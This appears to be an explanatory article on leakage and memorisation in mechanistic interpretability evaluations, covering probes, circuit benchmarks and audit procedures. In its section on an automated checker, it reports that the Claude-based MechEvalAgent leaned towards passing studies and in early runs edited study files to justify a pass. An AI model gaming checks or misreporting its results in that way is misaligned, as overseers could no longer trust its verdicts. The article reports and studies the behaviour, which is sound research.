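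This objection limits the result to behaviour that prompt edits can explain, but it isn't evidence that the tools work elsewhere. AI companies do use them elsewhere, in the safety reports they publish with new models. According to the post, most case studies in these reports omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is usually impossible to tell how much the tool added.

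## Can publication dates and near-identical samples spoil a test?

Both can spoil a test. Publication dates matter mainly when a language model does the interpreting, because its training data may include the answer. Near-identical samples can affect any method that researchers fit to data. For example, a probe may learn to recognise its training items and then be tested on near-copies of them.

### Temporal leakage with a fixed network

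Temporal leakage in the strict sense (L3.1), training on data from after the test period, seldom happens in interpretability. A finished network doesn't change, so it rarely matters when a researcher collected the prompts. The date does matter for claims about the future, such as a claim that a probe will detect misuse in next month's conversations. Users' topics change, so a researcher who shuffles a year of conversations before splitting them into training and test sets will probably overstate how well the probe works on new ones.

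The nearest counterpart is a language model that interprets a network after someone has published the answer, and may repeat it from memory.

### An agent that repeats published analyses

Haklay and colleagues studied this problem with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They chose six circuit analyses published between 2022 and 2024. Two were of indirect object identification, in different networks. The others covered acronyms, the colours of objects, entity tracking, and a "greater-than" task in which the network completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Four of the researchers had helped write the entity-tracking analysis.

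The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and had to work out what each component does. It could see which tokens an attention head attends to, convert a component's output into the words it makes more likely, and replace an activation with one from another prompt. After each round of results, it proposed several hypotheses and designed new experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

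Haklay and colleagues measured agreement with the published analyses in three ways. The first metric is the share of component descriptions that GPT-5, acting as judge, matched to the correct published description. The second is the same share for descriptions of whole groups. The third, which doesn't use the judge, pairs the agent's groups with the published groups in the most favourable way and counts the components that end up in the right group. The published analyses have between two and seven groups, so a judge that matched descriptions at random would be right between 14 and 50 per cent of the time.

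The agent came fairly close to the experts but rarely matched them exactly. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed batch of experimental results and answered in one pass, did about as well, so greater autonomy brought no consistent gain. Haklay and colleagues point out that their metrics score only the final answer, not the quality of the experiments. Claude may also have partly learned the answers in training.

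### Memory and informed guessing

To test for memory, researchers asked Claude to list the heads in the indirect object identification circuit of GPT-2 Small, without running experiments or searching the web. In the answer printed in their paper, Claude identified 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number and gave their published roles. It omitted the two heads that work against the correct name and added one that isn't in the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, so it may not have been independent either.

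The memorisation would have been easy to miss. Claude did not mention recognising the task while analysing the heads, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly, even though Claude could recite most of it, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a model hasn't memorised the answer.

For entity tracking, by contrast, Claude said each time that it did not know the circuit, but it often proposed a mechanism broadly like the published one. In one answer, it proposed that early heads link each object to its box, and later heads find the queried box and copy the object. This looks like informed guessing. Researchers have studied only a few circuits in detail, and there are not many plausible ways to do such simple tasks. Using a model trained before the answer was published would prevent recall but not this kind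 of guess.

Haklay and colleagues also tested whether the systems used the experimental results at all. They mixed the real results for indirect object identification with a randomly shuffled copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain the scores. At lower values of α, accuracy hardly fell, either because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still see the pattern in the results.

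The test can't rule out that memory helped when the results were clean. The agent's instructions identified each component by layer and number, so Claude could have recalled a head's role and then looked for results that fitted. The instructions also told Claude to base its conclusions only on the experiments, so it may have ignored what it remembered when the results clearly contradicted it. Renumbering the heads would be a more direct test.

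The published answers were not always reliable. One head in Pythia-160M had been labelled a previous-token head, but it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of 150 passages. In entity tracking, the original researchers had described 40 heads as fetching the correct object. One of these heads attended most to that object on 90 per cent of 500 prompts, but another did so on only 2 per cent. When a published label is wrong, an agent that repeats it will score better than one that describes the head accurately.

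### A score that needs no published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use the published descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ), then separately those that determine what it copies (OV), and compare the network's next-token probabilities before and after:

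distance = ½ × (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ. A silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, then shows whether heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
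| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, and the published groups usually did better than both. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups. In Pythia-160M, silhouette score and agreement were almost unrelated.

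Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it scores the grouping without checking the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly but misdescribe every group. It doesn't detect memorisation, because a grouping recalled from a paper gets the same score as one worked out by experiment. Its main advantage is that an agent gains nothing by repeating a published mistake.

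### Testbeds that later models have read about

Ground-truth testbeds have the same problem once their answers are public. InterpBench's planted circuits are public, and the paper on the model organism lottery describes its models' hidden quirks. Language models trained after their release may have both in their training data. This doesn't affect a method such as ACDC, which contains no language model, but it can make comparisons between explaining models unfair. A newer model may beat an older one only because its training data included the answers.

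Testbed builders could retrain the networks from new random weights, so the old layer and head numbers no longer apply. They could also plant new circuits and keep them private. Another option is to use an explaining model whose training ended before the answers were published, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their four published cases.

None of these steps rules out informed guessing. To measure it, a researcher can ask the same model to describe the components from the task prompts alone, score those descriptions in the usual way, and report how much the experiments improve the score. Haklay and colleagues quote such answers but don't score them with their three metrics.

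### Recognising the item instead of the property

Dependent samples (L3.2) are a more common problem because researchers often build probing datasets from a few templates, names and facts. Suppose a researcher words each of 250 facts in four ways and puts a random 80 per cent of the 1,000 statements in the training set. The chance that a test statement has at least one rewording in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Even if the researcher had labelled the facts "true" or "false" by tossing a coin, a probe that memorised each fact's label regardless of wording could score over 99 per cent on the test set, but it would score 50 per cent on new facts.

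Shared names can also lower a score. If each city appears in one true statement and one false one, a probe that has learned to associate a city with its label in training will misclassify the other statement.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can exploit repeated words. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that can learn that "walk" is a verb without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence.

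In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word in the vocabulary receives a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "walk" might be tagged as an adjective everywhere it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. All the scores below are from sentences that were not used in training.

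| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe predicted meaningless tags with 92.8 per cent accuracy on sentences outside its training set, because most of the words in those sentences also appeared in the training sentences. With no words in common, its accuracy would have been at chance. The coin-toss check described earlier would not have revealed this, because it gives every prompt its own random label. To detect dependence between training and test sentences, a check has to keep the random label the same within any group the probe could identify, such as all occurrences of a word, a name or a fact.

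Word recognition can also affect which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 per cent) than on its second (96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have higher accuracy only because it makes words easier to identify.

A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised words, but not that it did so on the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the score may not even reflect the probe's own capacity. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, although other tests had suggested that it was highly selective. A network's activations may already contain the information needed for the control task, such as which word is present. This matters more for choosing between types of probe than for leakage,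 because recognising words inflates the score whether that ability comes from the probe or the network.

As with other dependent samples, overlap between the training and test data is harmless if the claim is about data with similar overlap. Most words in ordinary English text are common, so the probe's 97 per cent accuracy is probably a fair estimate of how well it would tag similar text, but it is much weaker evidence that the network represents grammar.

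Researchers have adapted control tasks to other kinds of group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Position alone doesn't explain the probes' success, because at the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

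### Holding out regions and periods

A researcher can test for dependence directly by holding out whole groups. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and headlines from their names. With Llama-2-70B, the probe for world places had an R² of 0.91 on a random split.

They saw that the probe might get this score even if the network has no map. If the network only represents which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's coordinates from the training places and assign them to the test places. They therefore held out one country at a time, and did the same with states, boroughs and periods. The table gives their results for Llama-2-70B. For each item, the error is the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer to that item's true position than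 its own prediction is. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Dataset | Group held out | Error with random split | Error with group held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

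The error for countries more than doubled but remained far below chance, while the New York probe did little better than guessing. Dates were hardly affected. In plots of the held-out countries, the probe tended to put them in the right direction but not the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network has learned spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

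They also held out whole types of item, such as all books. The error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places and from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. For these creative works, holding out a type raised the error more than holding out a decade did.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) held out larger groups from the same data. When he held out each of five continents in turn, probes on Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B did worse than guessing the average coordinates. On a random split, their R² was between 0.76 and 0.88. Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five equal groups by year of death. Holding out each group in turn cut R² from 0.78 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.11 for Pythia.

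These drops are much larger than Gurnee and Tegmark's, partly because the tests are harder. A held-out country usually has neighbours in the training data, but a held-out continent forces the probe to extrapolate. R² also penalises a prediction that is in the right direction but thousands of kilometres out, so a negative value doesn't prove that the network has no map.

Barenholtz's other results do show that the random-split score is poor evidence of one. A rule that gives every place the average coordinates of its true country gets an R² of about 0.96, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated at only 0.35 with the true ones. The probes were therefore mostly getting the country right, which the random split had let them learn from other places in the same country.

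### New datasets for truth probes

Changing the dataset is another way to separate a property from the wording that goes with it. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined several published probes by measuring how well a classifier could do from the text alone. On New York City places, a classifier that used short runs of letters from the names reached an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the published Llama-2-7B probe and 0.36 for the 70B one. Place names there often contain a borough or a number, so these probe scores give no clear evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

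Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of a statement along a single direction. Garg's text classifier was near chance on most of their datasets, but it was right 97 to 99 per cent of the time on two sets of statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. A probe trained and tested on those statements could match that accuracy using only the number words.

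The probes passed a harder test. When Garg trained the text classifier on the two number datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it got 49 per cent right, while the published probes got 97 per cent. Garg expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over the text:

share = (probe − text) ÷ (ceiling − text) = (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

The wording learned from the number statements was useless for translations, so it can't explain the probes' success. This is good evidence that the probes detect something common to both kinds of true statement. They may still fail on other datasets. Barenholtz cites two studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which truth probes failed to generalise in basic ways.

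Garg found that a text classifier nearly matched published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or social class from a chatbot's activations. The probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate, and the classifier was 92 to 98 per cent accurate. Language models had written the conversations to reveal these attributes. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent. Some of its earlier accuracy had therefore depended on the training and test conversations coming from the same source.

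When training and test data come from the same source, both can also contain the same accidental correlation between two properties. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from one artificial grammar, with labels for tense, voice, sentiment and subject. They then correlated two properties in the training sentences only, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. Probes identified the properties about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and did worse above that. This decline showed up because the test sentences lacked the added correlation. If the test set had been a random sample of the correlated data, a probe that confused science with positive sentiment could still have scored well.

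## How can an interpretability study be audited for leakage?

An auditor can trace every choice in a study to the data used to make it, check that none of those data were also used to compute the score, and rerun the study with the real information scrambled or removed. No single check detects all eight kinds of leakage. Sampling bias (L3.3) is the hardest to detect, because rerunning a study on its own data can't show that the data came from the wrong population.

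### The seven steps

The table matches each audit step by analogy to the kinds of leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue. They did not propose this audit.

| Step | Catches or prevents | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its target distribution | L2 and L3.3, if the mismatch is plain from the claim | L1, L3.2 |
| 2. List every choice and the data it used | L1.1, L1.2, L1.3, L3.1, and L3.3 if the researcher dropped data | L1.4, L2 and L3.2, if nobody has noticed them |
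| 3. Split the data at the level of the claim, before any fitting | L1.1, L1.2, L1.4, L3.2, and L3.1 if the split is by date | L1.3, L2, L3.3 |
| 4. Select and tune using only the fitting data | L1.3 and tuning on the test data | All other kinds |
| 5. Rerun the whole study on shuffled labels or swapped explanations | L1 leaks that use the labels, L1.4 and L3.2 if shuffled in groups, L2 if explanations are swapped | L1.2 without labels, L3.1, L3.3 |
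| 6. Score the best rule that ignores the method's output | L2, and L3.1 if a language model already knows the answer | L1, L3.3 |
| 7. Score once on untouched data | L1.1 to L1.3, including any tuning that the earlier steps missed | L2 and L3.3, if the new data have the same source |

Before seeing any scores, the researcher should write down the claim, specifying the inputs, tasks and networks it covers and the information a user of the method would have. Otherwise, they may later narrow the claim to the cases where the method worked.

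The list of choices should include informal ones, such as rewording the explaining model's instructions after reading a few bad explanations. It should also record how many options the researcher tried, because picking the best of 50 equally good settings can raise the score by several points through luck.

Splitting at the level of the claim means holding out whole templates, tasks or networks, and keeping near-copies on the same side of the split. If data are scarce, the researcher can use block cross-validation, which divides the data into groups of related samples and holds out one group at a time. They have to repeat the selection and tuning in each round without using the held-out group.

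Shuffling has to start before the first step that reads the labels. Suppose a researcher picks latents using the real labels and shuffles only the labels for the final probe. The probe will score about 50 per cent, and the check will miss the leak in the selection. A dictionary trained without labels can stay the same in every rerun, which saves most of the computing. To test whether the real score beats chance, the researcher can calculate

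p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled runs)

so they need at least 19 shuffled runs to reach p = 0.05. The average shuffled score shows how much the study's procedure inflates a result when there is nothing to find. It would be wrong to subtract that amount from the real score, since leakage often adds less when the real signal is strong, as it did in the brain-scan predictions of age.

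The rule in step 6 depends on the method. For an automated explanation, it is a rule that does not use the explanation. For a probe, it can be a classifier that uses only the text, and for a circuit, it can be a random circuit of the same size.

In the last step, the researcher settles every choice, scores the method once on held-out data and reports the result. If they change the method because they dislike the score, they have used those data for selection and need new data to test the next version.

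### An invented study

The following study is invented, and so are its scores, except for two chance levels that are calculated.

A researcher trains a small testbed network to compute ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether a list in the prompt is sorted. They write 25 templates, make 40 prompts from each, and train a dictionary of 2,000 latents on the activations from all 1,000 prompts. They discard the 400 prompts on which the network's answer changes when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. On the remaining 600, they match each variable to the latent that most reliably fires when the answer is yes and stays silent when it is no. They repeat this for 20 sparsity penalties and report the best average match, 94 per cent. In the abstract, they claim that the method recovers the variables a network computes.

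Listing the choices exposes most of the leaks.

| Choice | Leak | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary on all the prompts | Its latents may fit peculiarities of the scoring prompts (L1.2) | Train on 15 of the templates |
| Matching latents to variables on the scoring prompts | Some latents match by luck (L1.3) | Match on the same 15 templates |
| Picking the penalty with the best match | The winner is partly lucky (L1), and ordinary networks have no known answer to tune on (L2) | Use five more templates, and pick by reconstruction error and sparsity |
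| Discarding 400 prompts | The score covers only prompts on which the method works (L3.3) | Keep every prompt |

The researcher starts by restoring the discarded prompts. The method matches the variables on only 79 per cent of these prompts, so the overall score falls to 88 per cent. They then refit everything on the 15 fitting templates, choose the penalty on the next five, and score on the last five. The score is 81 per cent if they still choose the penalty by how well the latents match the planted variables, and 77 per cent if they choose it by reconstruction error and sparsity, which they could also measure in an ordinary network.

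Shuffling the answers would have revealed the matches that were due to chance. If the latents behaved like independent coin flips, the best of 2,000 would match the shuffled answers on about 57 per cent of 600 prompts. After the repairs, the score on shuffled answers should be about 50 per cent.

Suppose instead that the researcher had split the prompts at random, with every template on both sides. Shuffling the answers prompt by prompt would not reveal the leak, because accuracy on the test prompts would still be about 50 per cent. Some latents may respond only to the template. Imagine that they all do, each firing on every prompt from about half of the templates and on none from the rest. If the researcher then gives all the prompts from a template the same random answer, the best of 2,000 latents will match about 83 per cent of the templates. It will score about the same on the test prompts,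 because they come from the same templates. To reveal the leak, the random answers have to stay the same within each group, as in the control task for parts of speech.

These repairs also leave prompt length as a cue to the answer. The program that writes the prompts tends to make the "yes" prompts longer, and a rule based only on length gets 70 per cent on the scoring prompts. The reported score of 94 per cent seemed to beat this rule by 24 of a possible 30 points, but the repaired score beats it by seven. The researcher should rewrite the templates so that length does not predict the answer, then fit and score the method again on new prompts.

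Even then, the evidence would come from one network, while the abstract makes a claim about networks in general. The researcher can narrow that claim, or run the whole procedure, without changing it, on other networks with known answers, such as those in InterpBench.

### Model info sheets and REFORMS

Two existing questionnaires cover part of this audit, though both are for scientists who use predictive models. The older is Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet. In answering its 21 questions, the researcher makes three arguments, one for each branch of the catalogue. The argument about features can be made for a whole set at once, which is useful for a dictionary with thousands of latents.

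Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheets on the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that the sheets would have detected every type of leakage they had found. This was an easy test, because they already knew what was wrong with the papers.

They note that nobody can verify the sheet's answers without the study's code, data and computing environment. They also warn that a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance, although a precise statement is easier to challenge than an omission, and that subtle leaks may slip past authors and reviewers who know little about machine learning. The last problem should be less common in interpretability, but the first two apply fully. The sheet also asks for arguments, so a researcher who sincerely believes that a cue is harmless can complete it without testing the cue.

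REFORMS, a broader checklist from August 2023, has 32 items agreed on by 19 researchers from fields including computer science, social science and biomedicine. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that the checklist also covers errors of interpretation, such as claiming that a clinical model is ready for use after testing it in only one setting. In interpretability, the equivalent would be a paper that reports an accurate score on one template but has a title that makes a claim about language models in general. The post acknowledges that a checklist is far from enough to fix these problems.

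### A benchmark with a private test set

With a private test set, someone other than the researcher does the final scoring. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, has one for most of its tasks. Researchers find circuits or variables on a training set, tune on a validation set and try out versions on a public test set, but only the organisers can run evaluations on the private set. For indirect object identification, the private prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets, so a method can't succeed by memorising names.

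Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe how the organisers score a submission. For circuits, a participant uploads either an importance score for every component or nine circuits of increasing size, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network. The organisers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculate

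faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) ÷ (m(network) − m(empty circuit))

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the original prompt's answer to the contrasting prompt's answer. A circuit that matches the whole network scores 1. One metric is the area under the faithfulness curve across the nine sizes, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the network. Because both metrics use every size, a participant can't pick the size that looks best.

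The benchmark's other track is about variables, such as the country a city is in. The participant uploads a featurizer, a function that re-expresses activations so that the variable occupies known positions. The organisers copy the variable's value from one prompt into another and count how often the network's answer changes as it should.

Four teams submitted ten methods to the 2025 shared task, an open competition run by the BlackboxNLP workshop. Averaging several ways of scoring connections worked well for circuits. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, it scored 2.43 on the first metric, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 2.30. No method had the best score on both metrics. The leaderboard was still open in November 2025, but there seems to have been no second shared task on the benchmark in 2026.

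MIB also includes a network from InterpBench, the only one in the benchmark with a known circuit. The results table has scores on this network for earlier methods but not for the submissions. The private test therefore shows that the submitted circuits reproduce behaviour on unseen prompts, but not whether the methods that found them can recover a known circuit.

A private test cannot expose a featurizer that computes a variable itself, because the featurizer will do so equally well on private prompts. In the variable track, non-linear featurizers raised the score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent, averaged over layers. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the network doesn't use, and they call for more controls. One option would be to train the same featurizer on a network with random weights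 and see how much of the score remains.

### An automated checker

Reviewers seldom check someone else's code, partly because it takes hours. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this check in *The Story is Not the Science*. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It reads a study's plan, code, data and report, reruns the experiments, and marks each item on a checklist as pass or fail.

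They tested it on 30 interpretability studies. AI agents had produced 20 of these, ten by repeating published analyses and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories written by human researchers. The most common consistency failure was on statistical significance, an item that requires error bars, confidence intervals or a statistical test for the main results. Overall, 80 per cent of the studies failed it, including all 20 by AI agents and four of the ten by humans, so the overall rate reflects the work of AI agents more than published research. A study that fails this item omits information readers need, but its results may still be correct.

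MechEvalAgent checked each study three times and counted it as failing if it failed any run, which can exaggerate the failure rate. If each run wrongly failed a sound study one time in ten, independently of the others, the study would be counted as failing 27 per cent of the time. But the rule doesn't explain the failure rate on significance, which was still 80 per cent when Bai and colleagues required two failures out of three.

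They attribute the instability between runs partly to vague checklist items and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid negative feedback. It tended to use ambiguities as grounds for a pass, and in early runs it sometimes edited the study's files to justify one. Three of the researchers applied the same checklist by hand. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on over 80 per cent of judgements overall, but on only 30 to 40 per cent of those about redundant code. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and reported 51 that they had not. Because each study had only one human judge, who was also a developer of the system, these figures don't show how often two independent experts would agree.

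The checklist has no item on whether fitting and scoring data were separate. The closest item is whether a finding holds on new data, and a single successful example satisfies it. A study could therefore pass every item even if its latents were selected on the scoring prompts.

By running the code, MechEvalAgent uncovered one undisclosed choice of data. An AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for its acronym circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 because the AI agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The hidden choice lowered this score, but the same shortcut could as easily have raised one. Nobody could have found it from the report alone, and versions of the checker that couldn't run the code agreed with the human judges only about 45 per cent of the time. A checker like this could also look for leakage if someone added suitable checks, since the code usually shows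 which data each step reads.

### Proposals for disclosure

Lin and Liu want conferences to add disclosure rules to their submission checklists. A paper would have to:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports the claim
- number its assumptions and give the evidence for each
- test each core assumption, or say what would count against it
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails

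Under the five rules, the researchers who studied the indirect object identification circuit would have had to state, among other things, that replacing activations does not switch on a parallel pathway. The rules would make the claim clearer, which helps with the first step of the audit, but a paper could follow all five and still report faithfulness on the prompts used for discovery.

Lin and Liu recognise that the new sections could turn into boilerplate. Their own audit suggests that disclosure is also hard to judge consistently. Two people coded the same 30 papers for how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions, and their agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though not having the full texts probably made it harder to agree. Questions about leakage can be more concrete, such as how many penalties a researcher tried or which prompts they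 used to choose between them, and two readers are much less likely to disagree about the answers.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that review should continue after publication. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their experiments weren't comparable. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Their initial suggestions include testing on random samples or complete datasets, reporting failures, and checking that a method's score falls when the labels are scrambled or the network is random.

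Lan and colleagues also propose tracking which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on. This could be especially useful for leakage, which spreads when researchers reuse data. Two of the civil-war papers inherited their error from an earlier paper's dataset, and with a record of dependencies, readers would have known which results to recheck. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that nobody should rely on their system until researchers have tested it in practice.

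### What does an audit cost?

Splitting a dataset leaves less data for each step. MIB has only 260 multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, divided into 110 for training and 50 each for validation, public testing and private testing. A score of 80 per cent on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is too large to distinguish most competing methods.

Holding out larger units, such as whole templates, can make the estimate even less precise. In the invented study, the 200 scoring prompts come from only five templates. If the method's lead over the length rule varied between templates with a standard deviation of ten points, the average lead of seven points would have a standard error of about 4.5, so the researcher could not be confident that the method beats the rule. Block cross-validation would use all 25 templates for scoring, but the researcher would have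 to train 100 dictionaries, one for each of the 20 penalties in each of the five rounds.

A private test becomes less reliable with use because each published score reveals a little about the data. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) allowed two submissions a week, or about 22 between the call in May and the deadline in August. If a participant submitted 22 equally good methods, each with a true score of 80 per cent and an independent error, the best would score about ten points too high on 50 questions and 2.4 points too high on 1,000. The real gain would be smaller because the methods are tested on the same questions, so their errors are not fully independent. Limiting submissions only slows the loss of reliability, so the organisers also need new questions from time to time.

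A shared test can also lead researchers to concentrate on one accuracy metric and neglect everything else they want from a model, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe in other fields. The risk is greater when few testbeds are independent. MIB takes its network with a known circuit from InterpBench, so success on both does not amount to two independent confirmations.

Interpretability researchers can get new test data more easily than doctors and political scientists, who have to wait for new cases. They can often write new templates in an afternoon and run the prompts through the network in minutes. New testbed networks take longer to build, so it makes sense to reserve some for the final score and develop the method on the others.

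Not every study needs every step. If a dictionary was trained on a single pass over billions of tokens, retraining it without a few hundred test prompts would waste compute. Listing the choices and trying a few simple rules takes little work, and either can show that a more demanding check is worth doing.
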